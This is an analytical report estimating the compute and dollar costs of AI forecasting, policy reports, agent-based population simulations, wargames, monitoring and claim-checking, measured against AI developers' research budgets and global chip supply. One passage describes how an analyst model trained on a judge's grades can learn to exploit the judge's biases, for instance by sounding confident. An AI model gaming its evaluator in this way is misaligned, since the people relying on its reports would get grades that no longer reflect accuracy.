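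The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the chips averaged 40% of that, training Grok 4 took the equivalent of 350 million H100-hours, or 350,000 times as much as OpenForecaster's final run and 17,500 times as much as the whole project. These ratios understate the compute behind the small forecasters, which started from models that other companies had already trained with much more compute. But a developer of a large model has also already done that training, and needs to add only the forecasting part.

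Turtel and colleagues' training run probably used even less compute than OpenForecaster's. It used about 20,000 practice answers, 1% of OpenForecaster's 2.2 million, from a model four times as large. If the answers were about equally long, the run took around 40 H100-hours, or $80. Training improved the model's Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.179. Taking the median of seven answers from the untrained model gave only 0.239, and a model seven times as large scored 0.211. A small amount of compute used once for training therefore improved accuracy more than using several times as much compute on every forecast.

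Turtel and colleagues work at Lightning Rod Labs, which had earlier trained Foresight-32B from the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The company's *Foresight-32B beats frontier LLMs on live Polymarket predictions* explains that it chose a live test because backtests always risk subtle leaks. Its *Foresight-32B* reports that the model scored 0.199 on 251 questions, against 0.205 for OpenAI's o3, a gap small enough that it could easily be chance. In Murphy's later backtest, Foresight-32B did no better than the baseline with no language model.

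Mantic's training raised its model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 on Metaculus's 100-point scale, slightly above the best general models. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, the gain was 3 points rather than 7. Mantic collected the research once, before training, so the model practised judging evidence but not finding it.

Afifi and colleagues let their model search during training. Generating its roughly 17,000 practice forecasts would have cost less than $200 at list prices. On 265 Polymarket questions, the trained model scored 0.254 (lower is better) at about 1 cent per question, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 at 24 cents. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, slightly better than either model. The questions were hard, the models could not see market prices, and the leak filter sometimes blocked pages the models requested. With prices available, the models scored between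 0.186 and 0.215, and the market scored 0.189.

None of these projects shows what training a very large model on forecasting would achieve. If compute grew in proportion to model size, repeating OpenForecaster's whole project with a model 50 times as large would take a million H100-hours and cost $2 million. A shortage of good questions may limit training before a shortage of chips does. According to *OpenForecaster*, a post about the project, training data is the main bottleneck.

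### Judging analysis without an outcome

Some policy analysis can use these methods. A report in favour of the strict export rule may predict that chip smuggling will fall within a year. If the government adopts that rule and good data exist, someone can check this prediction, but nobody can check what the report predicts for the mild rule. Comparing many past decisions can also mislead, because governments may tighten their rules when smuggling is getting worse. Bosse and colleagues call questions of the form "if policy X is enacted, will outcome Y occur?" perhaps the most promising next step, but have not yet tested them.

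Forecasts can be checked for logical consistency before the outcomes are known. If a model gives a 60% chance that smuggling will fall and a 60% chance that it won't, at least one forecast is wrong. Chandak and colleagues ran ten kinds of such checks on questions reaching as far as 2028. By one measure, OpenForecaster's contradictions were 15% smaller overall than the untrained model's, but 46% larger for questions paired with their opposites. These checks need only a few more model calls, but they can't show that a consistent set of forecasts is correct.

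A developer can also have one AI model grade another's analysis. Such judges are fairly reliable when they have a correct answer to compare with. Chandak and colleagues used two models to decide whether a forecaster's answer matched the true one, for instance when the two answers gave a person's name in different forms. The judges agreed with each other about 97% of the time and were right at least 95% of the time.

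Judging quality is harder. AI judges had given every question in Bosse and colleagues' final set the top rating for quality and clarity. Human forecasters who reviewed a sample of 149 accepted only 75%, finding 17% trivial or uninteresting and 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Some of this disagreement may be a matter of taste, but a ministry would have the same problem if its AI judge approved reports that its experts found useless.

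Turtel and colleagues point out that a judge that doesn't know the outcome has only the information the forecaster had, so it can pass on its own biases. If the judge and the analyst make the same mistake about how smugglers work, the judge will probably accept it. In preliminary tests, Murphy had a model read the reasoning from several BLF runs and produce a final forecast, which did worse than averaging the runs' probabilities. Having experts grade some of the same reports would show how far to trust a particular judge.

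These errors matter more if the judge's grades are used for training, because the analyst model will learn whatever gets high grades. If the judge gives confident reports higher grades, the analyst will learn to sound confident. Chandak and colleagues tested their model with a different judge from the one used in training, so that they would notice if it had learned to exploit the training judge's biases.

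Training on whole reports would also use much more compute than training on forecasts. With 10,000 policy questions and eight reports on each, the model would write 80,000 reports. At the earlier estimates of $18.84 per report and $4.80 per review, writing and reviewing them would cost about $1.9 million before any training on the results, compared with $40,000 for all of OpenForecaster's chip time. A cheaper model would reduce the cost, but the training would still rely on a judge's opinion of the reports rather than evidence of what the policies did.

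## When analysis needs large numbers of agents

A forecast takes one agent run five times, and the $341 policy report took only a few dozen agents. Other kinds of analysis need thousands of agents or millions of model calls. To answer a single question better, a government may want to simulate how a whole population would respond to a policy, or replay a possible crisis hundreds of times. It may also want to follow thousands of developments around the clock, or offer every citizen an assistant that checks claims.

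Running that many agents is now technically possible. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or more than a thousand, on engineering work. If 1,000 subagents each gathered as much evidence as the agent in the single-agent report, one job would cost $9,200.

### Simulating a population

A population simulation gives each agent a description of a person or household and lets it react to events. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for such simulations, runs each round in five steps. The program applies any scheduled events, such as a new train station, and shows each agent the news and surroundings that its person would see. Each agent then chooses an action. The program updates the simulated world with all the actions at once and records the results. In a study of segregation in Chicago, 19,235 simulated households decided in each of 15 rounds whether to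 move to another part of the city, for a total of about 289,000 decisions.

The cost of comparing policies this way is:

cost = agents × rounds × tokens per decision × price per token × runs per option × options

Suppose a ministry wants to compare ten versions of a fuel tax in a simulation with 10,000 agents, 100 rounds and 2,000 tokens per decision. One run uses 2 billion tokens. Because results vary by chance, the ministry runs each version 100 times. The example assumes that about 85% of the tokens are input and 15% are output, as Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured in *A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents*. The table below compares GPT-6.2 Astra, at the prices given earlier, with GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheapest models, which costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens.

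| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Input, 1.7 billion tokens | $170 | $13,600 |
| Output, 0.3 billion tokens | $150 | $12,000 |
| One run | $320 | $25,600 |
| 100 runs of one option | $32,000 | $2.56 million |
| 100 runs of each of ten options | $320,000 | $25.6 million |

With Astra, the whole comparison costs as much as 75,000 of the $341 reports.

A simulation could easily cost more if each round represents a short period. In AgentSociety, Zhang and colleagues' framework, a round normally represents five minutes, so a hundred rounds cover a little over eight hours and a month takes 8,640. A one-month run would cost about $28,000 with Luna and $2.2 million with Astra. Researchers could use weekly rounds to study a tax, but they would need much shorter ones to study an evacuation.

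Cutting the tokens per decision is risky because agents need some memory of what they have done. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Generative Agents, an early simulated town with 25 inhabitants. Agents of this kind lose coherence within hours of simulated time if they can't look up past experiences and periodically reflect on them.

When policy options start the same way, SocioVerse2 can copy the recorded actions from an earlier run up to the moment the policy begins, and call the model only for the rounds that follow. If the fuel tax starts after round 50, ten options need 50 + 10 × 50 = 550 rounds instead of 1,000, which lowers the Astra total to $14.1 million. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, also offers a 30% discount on Astra requests that can wait up to two hours. But each round has to finish before the next can start, so with waits that long, a run of 100 rounds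 could take more than eight days.

The largest savings come from not calling a model for every agent. In a SocioVerse2 study of social media, a language model controlled 300 influential users and simple rules controlled the other 700. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) simulated COVID-19 in New York City, using a few typical characters, or archetypes, to represent millions of agents. If 100 archetypes made all the decisions for the ministry's 10,000 agents, the Astra bill would fall from $25.6 million to $256,000.

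Another shortcut is to measure how often a model makes each choice in a given situation, then simulate a large population by drawing from those probabilities. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) compared such probabilities with the model's actual behaviour in 64 cases. The two differed significantly at the 5% level in four cases, about as many as chance would produce.

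Researchers may not need a language model when they already know the rules of behaviour. SocioVerse2 includes a test on ten classic simulations with 40 to 810 agents. Runs with language models scored 0.885 to 0.900 for agreement with the rule-based results, and reruns of the rules scored 0.911.

The ministry's project would take a lot of chip time for a ministry but little for an AI developer. Zhang and colleagues ran 10,000 agents on 24 Nvidia A800 chips, using a small model with 7 billion parameters, and each round took 81 to 98 seconds. Their agents used only about 410 tokens per decision. If time grows in proportion to tokens, the ministry's 1,000 runs would take roughly 300,000 chip-hours. The half of OpenAI's capacity that served research at the end of 2025 could complete them in about 20 minutes, even if an A800 were as powerful as an H100.

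### Do more simulated people give a better answer?

Adding simulated people has the same limit as averaging repeated forecasts. For a yes-or-no choice, the typical error of a simulated percentage is:

typical error = √(bias² + p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of agents, p is the share choosing yes, and the bias is the gap between the model's long-run average and the real population's. The next table assumes that the agents decide independently and 60% choose yes.

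| Agents | Bias of 20 points | Bias of 5 points | Bias of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.3 points | 16.3 points | 15.5 points |
| 100 | 20.6 points | 7.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 20.1 points | 5.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 10,000 | 20.0 points | 5.0 points | 1.1 points |

If only 40% of real drivers would drive less under the fuel tax, the simulation's bias is 20 points, and going from 100 agents to 10,000 hardly reduces the total error. If the bias were 1 point, a few thousand agents would be worth running.

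Measured biases are well above 1 point. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) estimates how many real people a model can replace by finding the number of simulated answers at which the margin of error becomes so narrow that it starts to miss the real result. On 385 questions about American opinions, GPT-4o could replace about 58 people, the most of the eight models tested. On school mathematics questions, no model could replace more than about 20 pupils.

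A random sample of 58 people has a typical error of about 6 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Surveying them at $10 per response would cost $580, so there is little reason to buy 10,000 simulated answers from such a model. The test included GPT-5 mini but none of today's strongest models, which may do better.

Better information about each person seems to help more than additional agents. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for two hours each, then simulated each of them. In an early version of the paper, the agents matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own when asked again, according to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*. The current version compares several kinds of information,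 using questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

| Source of the predicted answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Agent with demographic data only | 60.4% |
| Agent with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent with both | 72.8% |
| Open-weight model trained on other participants | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

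The interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of economic choices made for real money, and the agents remained too rational in economic games. Both weaknesses would matter in an analysis of a fuel tax.

Richer descriptions also make each decision more expensive. If every agent reread a 13,000-token interview before each decision, a single run would need another 13 billion input tokens. With Astra, that would cost $104,000 at full price, or $5,200 if all the interview text came from the cache. The interviews took about 2,100 hours of participants' time.

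A simpler method can do as well as language models on some survey tasks. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models as survey respondents, and the best scored 0.81 on a combined measure of realism. A statistical model fitted to other respondents scored 0.82, and real answers from the same people scored 0.89. The language models recovered the direction of the main effects, which makes them useful for a pilot study. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from an experiment on how people update their beliefs, and recommends using human data to estimate the size of an effect. A ministry considering a fuel tax probably already knows that the tax would reduce driving, and needs to know by how much.

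Better models may fix part of this. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested 85 models trained with different amounts of compute in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* More training compute steadily improved predictions of people's opinions, their behaviour in experiments and changes in their lives. The researchers expect performance on most opinion and behaviour tasks to improve quickly as models grow, but they saw no such improvement in matching people's aversion to risk. Predictions about groups who seldom appear in English web text also improved more slowly. If a simulation needs to be more accurate, training a better model therefore looks like a more promising use of compute than adding agents.

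### Copies that make the same mistakes

Human forecasters' errors are less correlated with each other than AI models' errors are. Spiro gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, compared with 0.77 for his three models.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested teams of up to 30 copies of one model on estimating unfamiliar quantities. The copies' random errors were practically uncorrelated, so averaging the estimates removed most of them, but the model's average error on each question remained.

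Using different models helped little. The average errors of any two models had a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme answers. If the errors had been independent, averaging 14 or 15 models would have cut them to just over a quarter of their size, but in three of the four comparisons they barely shrank. These models were small, but larger ones may not be more diverse, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

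In a population simulation, the agents may also be too similar. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 simulation studies. Most checked whether the average matched human data. Fewer checked the variation around that average, and those that did usually found less than among people. For example, a fuel tax that the average driver can tolerate may be ruinous for a nurse who works nights in a village without buses, but a simulation won't show this if all ten thousand of its agents behave like the average driver.

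One reply is that some questions concern only the total. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), agents playing cooperation games on a network matched human groups' overall level of cooperation but not their full range of individual strategies. Matching the overall level may be enough to estimate total fuel sales, but not to decide whom to compensate.

Researchers can also restore some of the variety. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, including too little variation and exaggerated experimental effects. Adding interviews and survey answers closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographic simulations and real people, and training an open-weight model closed 69.3%. Ziems and colleagues point out that post-training, the later stages that turn a model into a helpful assistant, tends to narrow the range of opinions the model expresses.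 A cheap model without post-training could therefore represent a divided public better than an expensive assistant.

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that even improved simulations should not inform important decisions without clear limits on how developers build, validate and use them. It also argues that populations should take part in simulations of themselves. Consulting them would require staff time and interviews, but hardly any compute.

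### When the number of agents changes the result

For an opinion survey, a few hundred agents will usually do as well as 10,000, but simulations in which agents interact sometimes need more. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) simulated gossip about people who treated others badly, with each victim telling four others. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions made with relevant gossip fell from 75% to 1.3%, and gossip almost stopped affecting behaviour. A small simulation would have greatly exaggerated how well gossip works in a city.

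Other results did not depend on size. When agents dealt only with fixed neighbours, the share who cooperated was the same with 10 agents as with 100,000. Wu and Xiao could often tell before a large run whether size would matter. For example, the population at which gossip's effect fades is proportional to the number of people each victim tells times how long the report circulates. A ministry could measure how agents respond to a message in a small test, calculate how many would receive it in a large population, and pay for the large run only if the calculation left serious doubt.

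Simulating physical crowding can also require as many agents as there are people in the real crowd, because a hundred agents in a stadium would never block an exit. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a simulation of a university graduation ceremony in a stadium, built for emergency planning, with about 13,000 agents representing students, families and friends.

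Rare groups are a weaker reason to run large simulations. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) argues that small demographic effects become visible only at very large scale. But if one person in 200 uses a wheelchair, a researcher who wants to study 500 wheelchair users doesn't have to simulate 100,000 people. The researcher can simulate those 500 and a few thousand others, then weight each group by its share of the population. This works as long as the result doesn't depend on the size of the crowd.

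### Replaying a crisis

Wargames need far fewer agents because each agent represents a government. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) had a single model play eight nations over 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose actions from a list, and another model call updated the state of the world. The program scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. If each nation takes one call per day and the world update takes another, a game takes (8 + 1) × 14 = 126 calls.

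cost = games × turns × (players + 1) × tokens per call × price per token

If each call uses 10,000 tokens, split between input and output as before, a game costs about $16 with Astra and 20 cents with Luna. Playing 100 games for each of ten options would cost about $16,000 with Astra, roughly 1/1,600 of the cost of the population simulation. The same formula works for a trade negotiation, with delegations as the players.

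The experiment ran each simulation ten times to allow for randomness. An outcome that occurs in one game in ten still has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten games. If one strategy leads to war in 10% of games and another in 15%, a ministry would need about 680 games of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at a total cost of $22,000 with Astra. It can afford that, but the games would measure how often AI models go to war, which may differ greatly from how often governments do.

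Varying the games is therefore more useful than repeating one of them. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) ran only 21 games, but used three models from different companies and several kinds of crisis, including alliance tests, contests for resources and fears of a first strike. Every pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. Preventing war against all three models in every kind of crisis is better evidence that a strategy works than 1,000 victories over the same opponent.

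A replay can also cover only part of a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) fixes the first nine rounds of a crisis and asks the model only for the tenth move. Only the language of the prompt changes, so it must explain any consistent difference in the decisions. At 10,000 tokens, one decision costs about 13 cents with Astra.

Repeated games also have to use the same version of the model. In Wu and Xiao's tests of a giving game, the share of agents that gave when they knew nothing about their partner rose from about 60% to 93% within days, even though the model's name stayed the same. A ministry that tested one strategy in March and another in April could mistake such a change for an effect of the strategy.

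### Watching many developments at once

A monitoring system reads a stream of documents, such as news articles, court filings and shipping notices, for signs of important changes. A small model can read everything and pass the few interesting documents to a stronger one, which compares them with earlier evidence and decides whether to alert somebody.

daily cost = documents × (cost of first reading + share flagged × cost per closer look)

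Suppose the system receives a million documents a day, averaging 1,000 tokens each. Luna reads them all and writes a 20-token verdict on each, which costs $110 a day. It flags one in 1,000, and Astra uses 50,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens on each flagged document, which costs another $480 a day. The total is $590 a day, or about $215,000 a year. If Astra did the first reading too, that step alone would cost $3.2 million a year.

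Searching for news costs more than receiving it. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the tokens for the text they return. An agency that ran one search on each of 10,000 topics every hour would pay $2,400 a day, not counting tokens.

Keeping forecasts up to date can cost even more. Running BLF every day on 10,000 open questions would cost about $6,300 a day. If the monitoring system reran BLF only on the 5% of questions with relevant news, the cost would fall to $315 a day.

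More agents help with monitoring, since a system that reads Vietnamese port notices can catch things that an English-language system can't. But each added agent helps less as the stream of documents grows, because many of the additional articles repeat the same reports. A filter that misses one kind of warning sign will probably miss it in every document. Adding a second cheap filter from another company would cost only about $110 a day at Luna's prices, though the two would tend to make the same errors, which would limit how much the second one caught.

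People are likely to be the bottleneck. If the system sent all 1,000 flagged documents to analysts who spent two minutes on each, their time would cost $5,000 a day at $150 an hour, more than eight times the cost of the compute. Spending more on the second stage would be worthwhile if it spared the analysts most of those documents.

### Checking claims for the public

An assistant that helps the public check claims uses little compute per answer but a lot in total. The user submits a claim, and the model searches for evidence, reads it and replies with its sources. The system can store an answer and reuse it when someone else asks about the same claim.

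yearly cost = users × checks per user × share of claims that are new × cost per check

Suppose each check takes one web search, 8,000 tokens of reading and a 500-token answer. Each check then costs 1.1 cents with Luna, including a one-cent search fee, and 9.4 cents with Astra. If 100 million people each checked one claim a day, the yearly cost would be as follows.

| Share of claims that are new | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Astra |
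|---|---|---|
| 100% | $400 million | $3.4 billion |
| 10% | $40 million | $340 million |

These are list prices, and a large operator could probably run its own search index for much less. It could also check popular posts once and show the result to everyone who reads them. The cost would then depend on the number of different claims, and checking a million new claims a day would cost $34 million a year with Astra.

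At this scale, having several models vote on each answer might not reduce the number of mistakes that reach the public. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

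A vote among 15 similarly priced models would cost about 15 times as much as one answer, and in this test it would have given the public worse legal information. Having the best model read the relevant law before answering is likely a better use of the money. If this took 20,000 more input tokens, it would add 16 cents per check with Astra, or 0.2 cents with Luna.

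## Total demand at different scales

A claim-checking service for 100 million people could cost $3.4 billion a year, while running BLF daily on 10,000 questions would cost about $2.3 million. Whether either sum would be significant for a large AI developer depends on how much compute its research already uses.

### OpenAI's research compute as a yardstick

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) estimated OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $9 billion for 2025, up from about $5 billion in 2024. The figure relies on press reports of the company's projections, so the true amount could differ by billions.

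Two later sources give similar amounts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and research took roughly half of its compute that year, or about $8 billion. The journalist Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports from audited accounts that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development. Zitron thinks this was most likely the cost of training models. The figure may include other services, and it excludes any payments to other cloud companies.

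The $9 billion figure lies between the other two, and using either of them instead would lead to the same conclusions. For 2026, if half of OpenAI's planned $50 billion goes to research, research spending would be about $25 billion. This could be too low, because research made up 64% of the $16.6 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025 for research and for serving customers. The same share of $50 billion would be $32 billion.

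### Five programmes and their cost

The totals in this table are original estimates, not published figures. Each multiplies an assumed volume by a price.

| Programme for one year | Cost | Share of $9 billion (2025) | Share of $25 billion (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 questions forecast daily at $0.10 | $365,000 | 0.004% | 0.0015% |
| 10,000 questions forecast daily at $10 | $36.5 million | 0.4% | 0.15% |
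| 50,000 long analyses at $1,000 | $50 million | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 20,000 analysts using $2,400 of agents a day, 250 days a year | $12 billion | 133% | 48% |
| An assistant for a billion people at $0.10 a day each | $36.5 billion | 406% | 146% |

The cheaper forecasts cost about as much as those of the hobbyist's unmodified template bot. The $10 forecasts cost about seven times as much as those of the best-funded Metaculus bots, and nobody has shown that spending so much improves accuracy. The $1,000 long analyses cost about three times the estimate for the four-team version. Producing 50,000 of them a year means 200 every working day, probably more than any one government could read carefully.

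The $2,400 a day is what the median OpenAI researcher's agents cost in October. The number of analysts is an assumption, meant to represent the whole analytical staff of a large government. They would be hard to count because they work under many job titles, from economist to intelligence officer. Calculating the smallest number of analysts that would make a difference avoids the need to count them.

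OpenAI's spending provides a check on the assistant's price. The company has about one billion users, according to Epoch AI. If inference took half of its $16 billion in 2025, it cost $8 per user, or about 2 cents a day. Half of the $50 billion for 2026 would be about 7 cents a day. These averages include business customers and coding agents, so a typical chat costs less. An assistant at 10 cents a day would therefore be comparable in size to ChatGPT. Even at 2 cents a day, it would cost nearly as much as all of OpenAI's research compute in 2025.

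### How many analysts use 1%

An analyst who uses $2,400 of agents a day for 250 days a year spends $600,000 on them. One per cent of $9 billion is $90 million, which 150 such analysts would use up. At the 2026 level, it would take about 420 analysts, a number that a single large ministry could easily employ.

Each of these analysts would still use far less compute than an AI researcher. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI's research compute in 2026 costs $12.5 million to $25 million per researcher, or 20 to 40 times the $600,000 per analyst. The analysts' total is large because there are 20,000 of them, compared with perhaps 1,000 or 2,000 researchers.

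An analyst probably could not make good use of $2,400 a day. That would buy seven four-team analyses, and reading each for an hour would fill the working day. Across 20,000 analysts, this makes 35 million analyses a year. The 50,000 long analyses in the table would give each analyst two or three a year, at a cost of $2,500 per person. Analyses for the same staff could therefore cost $50 million or $12 billion a year, depending on how they work.

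The next table keeps the number of analysts at 20,000 and changes only how much each one uses. The first three rows use the $341 estimate for a four-team analysis.

| Use per analyst | Yearly cost per analyst | Total for 20,000 | Share of $9 billion | Analysts who use 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One analysis a month | $4,100 | $82 million | 0.9% | 22,000 |
| One analysis a week, 50 weeks a year | $17,000 | $341 million | 3.8% | 5,300 |
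| One analysis every working day | $85,000 | $1.7 billion | 19% | 1,060 |
| $600 of agents a day | $150,000 | $3 billion | 33% | 600 |
| $2,400 of agents a day | $600,000 | $12 billion | 133% | 150 |

The $600 daily bill was the OpenAI median in August. A researcher's agents can spend that much because they write and test code, and a person doesn't have to read all of it. To spend as much, an analyst would need work that also requires little reading, such as monitoring, checking sources or running simulations. The fuel-tax simulation with 10,000 agents would cost $25.6 million with Astra, which is a year's allowance for 43 analysts at the highest rate.

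One analysis a week seems a more realistic guess for most policy staff. At that rate, even 20,000 analysts would use less than 4% of OpenAI's 2025 research compute. The guess could be wrong in a few years. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher also used agents only modestly.

### Which input decides the answer

Changing one input at a time shows which ones can raise total demand from negligible to large. Most of the ranges come from figures given earlier, but the numbers of analysts and users are assumptions.

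| Input that changes | Range | Yearly cost | Share of $9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per forecast, 10,000 questions daily | $0.004 to $1.40 | $15,000 to $5.1 million | 0.0002% to 0.06% |
| BLF runs per forecast, 10,000 questions daily | 1 to 100 | $456,000 to $45.6 million | 0.005% to 0.5% |
| Price per analysis, 50,000 a year | $19 to $6,800 | $0.9 million to $340 million | 0.01% to 3.8% |
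| Number of analysts at $2,400 a day | 150 to 20,000 | $90 million to $12 billion | 1% to 133% |
| Number of users at $0.10 a day | 10 million to 1 billion | $365 million to $36.5 billion | 4% to 406% |
| Price per user per day, 1 billion users | $0.011 to $0.094 | $4 billion to $34 billion | 45% to 381% |

For forecasting, neither price nor attempts can change the conclusion. To reach 1% of the yardstick, each of the 10,000 daily forecasts would have to cost about $25, or 39 times as much as BLF. At BLF's price, an agency would have to ask about 390,000 questions a day to reach the same level, and it would be hard to find that many worth asking.

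Total demand depends most on how many people use agents and how heavily each person uses them. The assistant would reach 1% of the yardstick with 2.5 million users at 10 cents a day each, and a popular app can have far more users. The price per check also matters, but even at Luna's 1.1 cents per claim, checking one new claim a day for each of a billion people would cost nearly half the yardstick. Reusing stored answers for nine in ten claims would cut the cost to about 4% of the yardstick.

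Long analyses could also become a large expense even if no more people used them, provided that greater depth kept improving them. By the earlier calculation, two rounds of improvement might raise the cost of an analysis from $341 to about $720,000. At that price, 125 analyses would use 1% of the yardstick, and 50,000 would cost $36 billion. A government would probably pay this price for an analysis of only a few decisions, such as those about war or nuclear weapons.

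Cheaper tokens would lower every total in the table if use stayed the same, but it often doesn't. At OpenAI, the cost of running the agents rose sharply in 2026 while token prices were falling. A forecast of analysts' demand therefore depends less on next year's token price than on whether their agents take on more useful work.

### Corrections for price and date

List prices overstate how much of a developer's compute the programmes would use. Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of the size of this error. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), so it spent about 55 cents per dollar of revenue. The expense appears to include research, in which case serving customers cost less than that.

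In OpenAI's 2025 accounts, as Zitron reports them, the cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, or 57% of the company's $13.07 billion revenue. This share may leave out some of the compute for free ChatGPT users. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, had to remove that compute from their estimate of sales and marketing costs, which suggests that the accounts had included some of it there. They raised their estimate of inference costs at the same time.

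Halving the list price is therefore a reasonable correction, though the margin on tokens sold at list price may be higher than the company average. The next table also includes a fifth of list price, in line with the margin DeepSeek claimed.

| Cost of the agents | 20,000 analysts | Share of $9 billion (2025) | Share of $25 billion (2026) | Analysts who use 1% in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $12 billion | 133% | 48% | 420 |
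| Half of list price | $6 billion | 67% | 24% | 830 |
| A fifth of list price | $2.4 billion | 27% | 10% | 2,080 |

The 2025 baseline makes analysis look larger relative to research than a late-2026 baseline would. With the newer baseline and the lowest price, the analysts' share falls from 133% to 10%, and the assistant's from 406% to 29%. Both would still be large enough for a developer to notice. The forecasts and the long analyses were already below 1% before these adjustments.

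By comparison, safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), though that week may not be typical. Six percent of OpenAI's estimated research compute spending for 2026 would be $1.5 billion, enough to cover 5,000 analysts who are heavy users at half of list price. At full list price, it would pay for the 50,000 long analyses 30 times over.

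Average costs can understate what a developer pays when it needs chips quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose to $9.9 billion. This was 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. According to TMTPost's Chinese-language news item *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), the expense included $5 billion of short-term commitments, which cost much more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic also returned to an operating loss that quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A developer that had to find capacity for thousands of new analysts within a few weeks might therefore pay far more than its average cost.

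### A share of the world's chips

OpenAI's research uses a small part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that buyers had acquired chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. All of OpenAI's work, including serving customers, used around 10% to 15% of the capacity in operation.

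The best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI's middle estimates for December 2025 are as follows.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Plausible range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
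| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

Much of the rest belongs to the same parent companies but serves other purposes. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses using Google's own models. Meta used about half of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see, according to outside estimates from mid-2025. Smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems for images, biology and robotics use some of the remaining compute.

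At $2 per H100-hour, running one chip all year costs $17,520. Dividing each programme's cost by that amount gives the number of chips it would use continuously. These are upper estimates because they count the whole list price as chip rental.

| Programme | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's total | Share of the world's 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily forecasts at $0.10 | 21 | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
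| Daily forecasts at $10 | 2,100 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 50,000 long analyses | 2,900 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 20,000 analysts | 685,000 | 39% | 4% |
| Assistant for a billion people | 2.1 million | 120% | 13% |

The 20,000 analysts would therefore use over a third of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, but only about 4.3% of the world's working chips. If chips took six months to install, the analysts' share of working chips would be nearly 6%, and the assistant's share would be about 17%.

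These shares should fall as the world installs more chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The total stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. Another tripling would bring the operating total to 48 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The analysts would use 1.4% of that total and the assistant 4%.

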